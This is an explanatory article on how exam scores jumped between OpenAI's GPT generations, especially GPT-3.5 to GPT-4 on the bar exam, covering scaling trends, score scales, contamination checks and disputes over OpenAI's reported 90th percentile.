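# Jumps in exam scores between generations of GPT models, and what they mean for forecasting AI

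## What is a jump in exam scores between model generations?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that takes in text and writes text in reply). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's results on more than thirty exams and contests written for people, including a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test that most US states require of new lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed near the 90th percentile of human test takers, though researchers have since disputed that percentile. GPT-3.5, the company's previous main model, scored 213, near the 10th percentile.

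A jump is a large difference between the scores of two successive models on the same exam. Someone who gave GPT-3.5 the bar exam in late 2022 would have found that it did worse than about nine in ten candidates. The question for forecasting is whether they could have predicted, from that result or those of earlier models, that the next model would do better than about nine in ten.

Exams were a natural way to show off a new model because most people have taken one, and many have a rough idea of how hard it is to become a lawyer. On MMLU, an AI researchers' test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%, but those figures mean little to an outsider. Thousands of people take an exam, so a developer can report how a model ranks among them. That comparison assumes that a score reflects the same competence in a machine as in a person, and OpenAI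 itself wrote that GPT-4 was less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios.

### How developers train a GPT model

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values (175 billion in GPT-3). In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts those values so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

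Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". From the first three words, the model computes a probability for "chocolate", and it does the same for every other token. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are added up and divided by the number of tokens. A probability of 0.1 for "chocolate" adds 2.30 to the sum, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and certainty adds nothing. Some authors call loss log-perplexity.

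Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can raise it by building a bigger network or training on more text. Loss falls as compute rises, regularly enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models with a scaling law, a fitted formula relating loss to compute. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can also be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

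Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pre-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a good grade. Kaplan describes this stage as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Post-training seems to have done little for GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after post-training, and concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pre-training.

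A rise in scores after 2024 need not mean that the developer trained a bigger model. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, most language models used to get about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to put far more compute into post-training and get a good return on it. The results were "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it says this figure is rough and varies by test.

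### Generations and their dates

A generation is one of a developer's successive main models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, as distinct from the smaller updates in between. These are OpenAI's main models since 2020, along with the updates and side branches that matter most for exam scores:

- May 28, 2020: GPT-3
- November 30, 2022: ChatGPT, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5
- March 14, 2023: GPT-4
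- February 27, 2025: GPT-4.5
- April 16, 2025: o3, a reasoning model outside the GPT numbering
- August 7, 2025: GPT-5
- December 11, 2025: GPT-5.2
- April 23, 2026: GPT-5.5
- July 2026: GPT-5.6
- September 3, 2026: GPT-6 Astra
- November 17, 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

The numbers in GPT models' names are product labels that only loosely reflect the underlying training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, but that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 each came from a separate round of pre-training, despite sharing the number 4. Most of the other models are modifications of one another, but OpenAI does not publish which came from which.

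Recent generations also include more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models at different prices. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 came out as two models, Astra for demanding professional work and Sol for everyday use. An exam score for "GPT-6.2" is therefore incomplete without the name of the model tested.

### How an exam turns answers into a score

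A candidate's raw mark is the number of points earned on the exam. Some sittings are harder than others, so examiners convert raw marks into scaled scores, and a given scaled score should represent the same standard at every sitting. The bar exam uses a 400-point scale of this kind, combining multiple-choice questions, essays and practical tasks. Each state sets its own pass mark on that scale. New York's was 266 in 2023, so GPT-3.5 would have failed there by 53 points and GPT-4 would have passed by 32.

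A percentile is the percentage of a specified group of human test takers who scored below a given score. The group must be specified because a bar exam score of 298 would rank differently among first-time takers than among people retaking the exam after failing.

Percentiles do not rise in proportion to scaled scores. OpenAI reported three results on the verbal section of the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. GPT-3.5 scored 154 out of 170, at about the 63rd percentile. A version of GPT-4 that could not take in images scored 165, at about the 96th, and the full GPT-4 scored 169, at about the 99th. The first 11 points raised the percentile by about 33, and the next four raised it by about three. Human scores cluster around the middle of the scale, so a candidate who gains a point there overtakes many more people than one who gains a point near the top.

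Some exams report only a grade band. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, are graded from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5, the top grade, in AP Biology. About 15% of candidates get a 5, so the grade puts the model between the 85th and 100th percentiles, and OpenAI plotted the lower figure to be conservative. A model can also improve without its grade changing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got a 2 in AP English Literature, and the grade doesn't show whether GPT-4 wrote better essays.

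Scores reported as the share of questions answered correctly can also be converted to log-odds, which matters a good deal for trends. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong, or ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share right. Epoch AI measured progress in percentage points when it compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, but acknowledged that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder, and more significant, than going from 50% to 55%. Log-odds allow for this. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and going from there to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. In log-odds, the same gain in percentage points counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

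### A step and a smooth trend

Two scores are enough to show a jump. A step is a gain much larger than the earlier trend would give over the same interval of time or compute. A trend is smooth if each new point lands close to where the earlier ones would have put it. Anyone who calls a result a step therefore has to specify both axes and the earlier points. OpenAI's table of exam results covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it shows a jump on the bar exam but cannot show a step by itself.

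A gain can be enormous without being a step if it follows the existing trend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. According to METR measurements cited by Epoch AI, GPT-4 managed tasks 36 times as long as GPT-3 did, and GPT-5 managed tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 did. Both gains were in line with the longer-term trend, which was already very steep.

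The horizontal axis could be release order, time or training compute, and each has drawbacks. Release order spaces the models evenly, although ChatGPT launched two and a half years after GPT-3, and GPT-4 followed only three and a half months later. Time matters to someone making plans, but release dates also reflect decisions unrelated to ability. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Compute is the closest of the three to the cause of improvement, at least within one method of training. But OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders must estimate it.

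The choice of units for the vertical axis, such as marks, percentiles or log-odds, can by itself determine whether scores appear to jump. Suppose five models take an exam, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. People who take the same exam average 66%, and their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

| Model | Month of release | Training compute (A = 1) | Questions right | Log-odds | Percentile among people |
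|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5% | −3.0 | below 1st |
| B | 24 | 10 | 18% | −1.5 | below 1st |
| C | 48 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 10th |
| D | 54 | 1,000 | 82% | 1.5 | 90th |
| E | 78 | 10,000 | 95% | 3.0 | 99th |

A plot of percentile against compute shows a step between C and D. The first tenfold increase in compute added almost nothing, the second added about 10 percentile points, and the third added 80. A plot of log-odds against compute, with each tenfold increase taking up the same width, is a straight line because every increase adds exactly 1.5. A forecaster who had seen only A, B and C would have extended that line to predict 82% right for D, and would have converted that to the 90th percentile using knowledge of how people score on the exam. Someone looking only at the percentiles would have had no reason to expect such a large gain.

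The step reappears when the log-odds are plotted against time. A, B and C came out two years apart, and the log-odds rose by 0.75 a year. D came out six months after C. At that rate, the gain would have been about 0.4, but it was 1.5 because the developer increased compute faster than before.

It was easy to choose numbers for the table that reproduce the bar exam's 10th and 90th percentiles, so the match is not evidence about what happened with GPT-4. Also, any series that keeps rising will look straight on some vertical scale, so finding such a scale afterward proves very little. A smooth trend helps forecasters who chose the axes beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the result, and who had enough earlier points to fit a line. The dispute over "emergent" abilities is about whether an ability can be truly absent in small models and present in large ones, so that no choice of axes would have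 helped.

Real data can also contain a step. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plotted the loss of 13 of these models against their release dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Over the nine months to November 2026, the new rate gives a fall of nearly 0.12, compared with less than 0.02 at the old rate.

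Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pre-training loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which pre-training loss does not measure. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. The plot's horizontal axis is time, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2026 acceleration came from using more compute and how much from using it more efficiently.

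## Which exam scores rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and which did not?

OpenAI published 34 exam and contest results for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher on 26 of them, the same on seven and lower on one. The bar exam had the largest percentile gain, about 80 points, so it is not representative of the rest.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI took its questions from recent, publicly available official exams and from practice exams in study guides published in 2022 and 2023. Collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and Stanford's CodeX center ran the bar exam.

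In multiple-choice sections, OpenAI used few-shot prompting: the prompt began with several worked questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct letter. The model then wrote its own explanation for the real question and chose a letter. OpenAI collected most of these exam papers in pairs. It adjusted its method on one paper and ran the other once for the reported score, so it could not tune the prompts to the scored paper. The model's answers are partly random, so a second run could have given a somewhat different score.

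The model also answered each free-response question only once. One or two hired graders with experience with the exam marked the essays where writing quality counted. OpenAI marked the other free responses itself, using the official rubrics.

OpenAI combined the sections of each exam into one score using the best public approximation of the exam's own formula. For the GRE, this meant multiplying the share of correct answers by 40 and adding 130, so GPT-3.5's 147 on the quantitative section means 17 of 40 questions right, and GPT-4's 163 means 33. OpenAI then converted each score to a percentile using a published distribution of human scores. Its chart shows only the low end of each grade's percentile range, so AP Calculus BC appears to rise from 0 to the 43rd percentile. The real gain could be from 36 to 59 percentile points, because GPT-3.5's grade covers the 0th to 7th percentiles and GPT-4's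 covers the 43rd to 59th.

### Questions the model had already seen

Published exams can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked for this by searching GPT-4's pre-training text for three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols. If any of the three matched, OpenAI counted the question as seen. It then calculated the exam score with and without the seen questions and reported the lower one.

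On most exams the two scores were the same. The biggest exception was the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools, where 39% of the questions had a match. GPT-4 scored 163 (about the 88th percentile) on the full test and 169 (about the 97th) without the seen questions. It got 84% of the unseen questions right but only 64% of the seen ones. Memorization would produce the opposite result, so the seen questions were probably harder.

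The search would miss a reworded question, and it covered only pre-training data. OpenAI published figures only for GPT-4, so they don't show how many of the questions GPT-3.5 had seen. OpenAI could not calculate a second score for GRE Writing (100% matched), AP English Literature (92%) or AP English Language (79%), because most or all of the material had a match. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on any of the three, so seeing the essay prompts in training can't have helped it much.

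### The scores

The table gives 16 of the 34 results, with percentiles in parentheses. "Text only" is the version of GPT-4 that could not take in images. The USABO is the American biology olympiad, and the AMC 10 and AMC 12 are mathematics contests for high-school students. Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates each contestant.

| Change | Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4 |
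|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | Uniform Bar Exam | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
| | LSAT | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| | GRE Quantitative | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| | USABO semifinal, of 150 | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| | AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| | AP Macroeconomics | 2 (33rd–48th) | 5 (84th–100th) | 5 (84th–100th) |
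| | AMC 12, of 150 | 30 (4th–8th) | 48 (19th–40th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| | Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% | 77% |
| Small rise | SAT Reading and Writing | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) | 710 (93rd) |
| | AP US History | 4 (74th–89th) | 4 (74th–89th) | 5 (89th–100th) |
| | Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |
| No change | GRE Writing, of 6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
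| | AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| | AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| | AP Psychology | 5 (83rd–100th) | 5 (83rd–100th) | 5 (83rd–100th) |
| Fall | AMC 10, of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |

### What the large rises have in common

GPT-3.5's starting scores explain part of the pattern. It already had the top grade in AP Psychology, AP Art History and AP Environmental Science, which accounts for three of the seven results that did not change. On SAT Reading and Writing it was at the 87th percentile, so it had little room to improve.

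Three sommelier exams show the effect of the starting score more clearly, because they cover the same subject at increasing difficulty. GPT-3.5 scored 80% on the introductory exam, 58% on the next and 46% on the advanced one. GPT-4 scored 92%, 86% and 77%. The gain on the advanced exam was 31 percentage points, more than twice the 12 points on the introductory one. The gains are much more even in log-odds, at about 1.1, 1.5 and 1.4.

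Not every low score rose much, though. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both near the bottom in AP English Literature and on Codeforces.

The gains also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 was already good at history and psychology. Many of the big gains came in subjects that involve calculation, most of which were weaker for GPT-3.5, though it reached the 70th percentile on SAT Math. Besides calculus and macroeconomics, GPT-4 went from a 2 to a 4 in AP Chemistry and from a 3 to a 5 in AP Statistics. But the gains were smaller on problems designed to be hard for people who know the methods. On Leetcode, a site with practice problems for programmers, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, compared with 12 for GPT-3.5. It solved 21 of 80 medium ones, up from eight, and three of 45 hard ones, up from none. GPT-4 may have become much better at applying a standard method and only a little better at finding a method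 when none was obvious, though OpenAI did not test this directly.

GPT-4 could write essays that earned high marks, but it had trouble with English as a subject. In OpenAI's marks for each section, graders gave it full marks on the free-response section of AP Art History, 95% in US History and 91% in World History, but only 39% in English Literature and 53% in English Language. It also got only 53% of the multiple-choice questions right in English Language. These marks count against the explanation that GPT-4 improved at multiple choice but not at essays, even though the four results that stayed the same with room to rise were all on exams that include essays: GRE Writing, the two AP English exams and AP World History.

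These are small samples, since each AP English exam has three essays, marked by one or two people. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3.5's marks by section, so outsiders cannot compare how the two models did on the essays. In World History, the text-only GPT-4 would have risen to a 5 on the full exam, but OpenAI reported the 4 it got after questions it had already seen were removed.

### How much image input added

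GPT-3.5 could not process images, so when a multiple-choice question included one, OpenAI gave the text-only models a placeholder with a meaningless file name. On AP Statistics, a common wrong answer was that the problem could not be solved because there was no graph. For free-response questions, OpenAI described the images in words for every model, so all the models had the same information.

The fair comparison with GPT-3.5 is therefore the text-only GPT-4, which still shows most of the gains. Image input changed only nine of the 34 scores, raising seven and lowering two. It added nothing on the bar exam, calculus or macroeconomics. The text-only model achieved 12 of the 14 points gained on the LSAT and 10 of the 16 gained on GRE Quantitative. The other six GRE points may not all be due to the images, because a mismatch in OpenAI's code meant that it extracted the answers slightly differently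 for the two versions. OpenAI believes that this made little difference.

The text-only version of GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on 24 results, ties on 10 and loses on none. The one fall, on the AMC 10, occurs only with the version that takes images. That contest has 25 questions worth six points each, so the fall from 36 points to 30 is a difference of one right answer, from six to five. Each question has five options, so random guessing would average five right, with a standard deviation of two. GPT-3.5 and both versions of GPT-4 all scored at about that level. GPT-4 with images also got 10 right on the AMC 12, which is meant for older students, so the AMC 10 result is not good evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability.

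### Where the gain came from

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. It based this on the multiple-choice sections, where the base model (GPT-4 before post-training) averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%.

The post-trained model did better than the base model on AP Chemistry (72% against 58%), GRE Quantitative (68% against 58%) and the AMC 12 (32% against 20%). The base model did better on AP Microeconomics (90% against 77%) and AP Calculus BC (67% against 58%), and it scored higher on 15 of the 28 papers and sections in total. Many of these have only 25 to 60 questions, so some differences of this size would arise by chance. Across all 28, the differences roughly cancel out.

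The result suggests that someone forecasting the next model's multiple-choice scores should have looked mostly at pre-training, where loss already followed a known curve. It is weaker evidence about the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI made the comparison only for GPT-4, and a full account would also need GPT-3.5's base model. OpenAI also left out free responses, because its method of collecting them favored a model trained to follow instructions. Half of the bar exam is written, so the comparison doesn't show where that part of the gain came from.

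### Exams that OpenAI did not choose

OpenAI picked the exams, ran most of them and marked many of the answers, so independent tests of the same models are a useful check, and some support OpenAI's results. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) covered the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. Each has 120 questions with five options and a pass mark of 60%. GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 184, and a version from January 2024 passed 222. Counting passes makes the change look more abrupt than the marks would, but GPT-4 clearly did better, and in a language other than English. The June version still failed every exam in several dental specialties, including orthodontics.

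Scores on one economics exam barely rose. Steven Landsburg, a professor at the University of Rochester, gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, nine questions from recent final exams in a second-year course. He reported a score of zero in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), on his blog The Big Questions, and said he had expected at least a few right answers. A reader then submitted the questions to GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 90, according to the blog's *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023). Landsburg put the median for students at around 75%.

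In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A buyer who likes both equally wants to choose whichever is better for society. GPT-4 chose the pear and correctly explained that monopolies are inefficient, but the right answer is the apple. In a competitive industry, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, while a monopolist charges more than that cost. Since the prices are equal, the apple must have used fewer resources.

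In another question, 100 identical people wait in line each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government starts giving them free coffee that costs $1 a cup to provide and is worth 75 cents a cup to them. GPT-4 multiplied the 25-cent difference by 100 and put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because free coffee makes the line more attractive, so people will wait longer or get up earlier until the extra trouble cancels out the benefit.

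GPT-4 had earned a 5 in AP Microeconomics. *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics* (Geerling, Mateer and colleagues, 2023) placed ChatGPT at the 91st percentile in microeconomics and the 99th in macroeconomics on a standard test, among students finishing an introductory course. Contamination could explain the contrast with Landsburg's questions, but OpenAI found matches in the training data for only 2% of the AP Microeconomics questions. The kind of question seems to matter more, because Landsburg's lead a student who has memorized the textbook to a wrong answer. The AP results hint at the same weakness, since GPT-4 got 90% of the multiple-choice questions in microeconomics right but only 45% of the free-response marks.

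The score of 4 is imprecise. Landsburg marked the answers knowing who had written them. When he turned graphs into equations for the model, he left an assumption out of two questions, and he made an arithmetic mistake in one of his own solutions. Several readers argued that the coffee answer depends on how the line forms. Landsburg replied that he would have given credit for such reasoning, but that GPT-4 had missed the economics altogether. The students had also just taken his course, and one reader doubted that people with more standard training would do well.

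Another reader got GPT-4 to choose the apple by telling it to consider only this one purchase and to calculate the gain step by step. So the model could do the reasoning, but only when prompted, which makes it less useful to someone who doesn't already know where the trap is. The exam therefore measured the model with one particular prompt, as OpenAI's exams did. Results on professors' exams also vary a good deal. Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* describes how GPT-4 got an A on a midterm by the economist Bryan Caplan.

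No one seems to have published a retake of all nine questions by a later model. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) tried some of them on an Anthropic model, which gave textbook answers and reached the right ones only after several rounds of leading questions. In *What Aspiring Economists Aren’t Being Taught* (August 2024), Landsburg wrote that the latest ChatGPT still could not solve the fruit problem. Both attempts came before OpenAI's first reasoning models, which may well do better. In a test described on Econlib, an economics website, a small version of GPT-4o failed a different trick question despite repeated hints, and readers reported that the reasoning model o1 got it right.

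A retake now would be hard to interpret, because Landsburg's questions and answers have been online since April 2023. New exams avoid that problem. In spring 2025, Blair-Stanek and Tobin gave o3 their own final exams at the University of Maryland's law school and graded its answers on the same curve as the students' (*Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, 2026). Its grades ranged from B to A+.

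## How large was the jump on the bar exam?

GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the 400-point bar exam. Among people taking the exam for the first time, that moved it from about the 2nd percentile to about the 62nd. OpenAI reported a rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which is 80 percentile points instead of 60, mainly because its figures are based on a weaker comparison group. There are also doubts about the essay grading, which accounts for half of each score.

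### What candidates have to do

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days.

| Part | Points | Content | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 120 | 6 essay questions | 3 hours |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 80 | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours |

Most MBE questions describe a fictional case and offer four answers. In one sample question, a man whose car was hit by a train sues the railroad, and the key issue is whether the train sounded its whistle. The railroad wants to call a neighbor who wasn't there that day but says the train always whistles when she is home. The right answer is that the court should admit her testimony as evidence of a routine practice.

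In the MPT, candidates get a case file and a small library of legal sources, which they use to write a document such as a memo. They have to rely on those sources even where real law differs.

Pass marks run from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and 270 is the most common. States generally set no minimum for each part, so a candidate with a strong MBE score can pass with weak essays.

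### GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice questions

For *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Bommarito and Katz gave an official MBE practice exam to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They tried seven prompt styles, such as asking for a single letter or for a letter with an explanation. The model did best when they asked it to rank its top three choices, getting 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student.

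It nearly matched students on evidence (63% against 65%) but got only 35% in criminal law, where students averaged 71%. Bommarito and Katz also trained the model further on 200 other practice questions, but all six resulting models did worse than the original.

The right answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model knew a good deal of law and that the exam's deliberately confusing wording might explain many of its mistakes. The next model would have beaten the average student just by learning to choose correctly between those two answers. But the 71% figure is weaker evidence of legal knowledge than it seems, because when the model's first choice was wrong, its second was right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the other three answers.

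### GPT-4 on the whole exam

Bommarito and Katz thought a model might well pass the MBE within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so within three. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, ran the simulated exam behind OpenAI's figures, and released a draft in March 2023. Two of the four authors worked at Casetext. The team used a newer MBE practice exam and gave it to a series of OpenAI models:

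| Model | MBE questions right |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT, early version | 49.2% |
| GPT-4, early version | 75.7% |

The first three models in the table are smaller versions of GPT-3, so the scores reflect differences in size as well as age. None of the three beat the 25% expected from guessing, and text-ada-001 scored so far below it that it probably often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-2 could not handle the prompts consistently.

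GPT-4's gain over ChatGPT varied widely by subject. The score in contracts rose from 48.5% to 88.1%, but the score in real property rose only from 67.8% to 79.7%, because ChatGPT was already slightly ahead of students there. GPT-4 still scored below students in torts and constitutional law. Across the seven subjects, ChatGPT's top two choices included the right answer about 68% of the time, and GPT-4's first choice alone was right more often than that.

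For the written parts, Katz and colleagues used the questions from the July 2022 exam. They gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT one sub-question at a time, because both models wrote fuller answers that way. The practical tasks (the MPT) were too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI supplied a version that accepted longer text. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, marked the answers out of 6, and most states treat a 4 as a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both written parts. ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the practical tasks.

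The two models' essays were about equally long but differed in legal detail. On a question about expert testimony, ChatGPT missed one of the four conditions in the relevant rule and discussed an irrelevant rule. GPT-4 covered all four conditions but made mistakes elsewhere, for instance on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also get wrong.

| Part | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gain |
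|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | 116 | 157 | 41 |
| MEE | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| MPT | 37 | 56 | 19 |
| Total | 213 | 297 | 84 |

The total of 297 uses GPT-4's average MBE result over several prompts and settings. Using the best combination of prompt and settings would raise the total to at least 298, the figure in OpenAI's table. Slightly more than half of the gain came from the written parts.

### Why GPT-3.5 has two MBE scores

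Some sources put GPT-3.5's MBE score at about 45% and others at about 50%. For text-davinci-003, the difference comes mostly from the method. It scored 50.3% with the best prompt on the older practice exam and averaged 45.1% over all runs on the newer one. According to Katz and colleagues, its average on the older exam was 42% to 46%, so it did about equally well on both.

ChatGPT is also a GPT-3.5 model, and its 49.2% happens to be close to the other model's best result. Sloan reported ChatGPT's score as about 50% in a March 2023 Reuters story, while *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) lists GPT-3.5 at 45.1%. Both figures are correct, but they refer to different models. OpenAI's table gives GPT-3.5 213 points, which matches ChatGPT's total, so the corresponding MBE gain is from 49.2% to 75.7%, or 26.5 percentage points.

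### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's report cites no source for its bar exam percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for one. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for total scores. The most likely source was a footnote in the March 2023 draft of *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The footnote mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration", on which ChatGPT would fall below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 would approach the 90th.

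The chart came from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which used its own similar exam at the time and published percentiles for it. Law students usually graduate in spring and first take the exam in July, so many February candidates have already failed it. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. Repeaters also do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, compared with about 282 on a July chart.

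Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score on the July 2018 chart, the latest available for a July exam, and found it at about the 68th percentile. But repeaters also make up about 23% of July candidates nationally, and they score 16 points lower on the MBE than first-time takers. No one publishes a score distribution for first-time takers alone, so he estimated one.

He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average on the MBE is 143.8, and states scale the written parts to have about the same average, so he doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam. To find the standard deviation, he used the pass mark and first-time pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates:

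σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the share of candidates who failed by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below it. GPT-3.5's score of 213 is 2.1 standard deviations below the average, and about 2% of the curve lies below it.

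Finally, Martínez compared the models only with people who passed, using a pass mark of 270. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore beats 31 of every 69 people who pass, which puts it at the 45th percentile. His abstract gives the 48th, but in his table that percentile corresponds to a score of 300, so the abstract's figure is probably based on a rounded score.

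The table gives his estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 2nd to 90th | 10th to 95th | 1st to 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 1st to 68th | 7th to 86th | 0th to 48th |
| First-time takers | 2nd to 62nd | 6th to 79th | 0th to 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 0th to 45th | 0th to 69th | 0th to 15th |

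### How much of the jump is left

Replacing OpenAI's figures with those for first-time takers lowers GPT-4's percentile by 28 points and GPT-3.5's by 8, so the jump shrinks by only 20 points, from 80 to 60. Martínez himself called the improvement impressive, and arguably no less so than before, because GPT-3.5 had started lower than OpenAI reported. News coverage focused on GPT-4. Live Science, for example, said in the headline of *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* that the model had not even broken the 70th percentile.

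OpenAI's estimate of the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 was too high even on the February chart, which puts the model's score at about the 2nd. OpenAI wrote "about the 10th" in its table, where the draft had "below the 10th". If OpenAI had used the chart consistently, it would have reported a jump of 88 percentile points.

Live Science reported that Martínez told a course for lawyers that GPT-4 was most accurately compared with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare it with an actual lawyer. First-time takers are the better group for measuring progress between models, because everyone who passed scored at least 270. A model that improved from 213 to 269 would stay at the 0th percentile among those who passed.

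The percentile is not a good measure of legal skill, whichever group GPT-4 is compared with. Martínez notes that candidates have little professional reason to score far above the pass mark, and that GPT-4 absorbed so much text in training that it in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, an article in the bar examiners' magazine, Oranje (2023) was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score.

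Katz and Bommarito rejected the correction soon after Martínez first posted his paper in May 2023. They told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023). They said they had thrown out some high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set later law students back.

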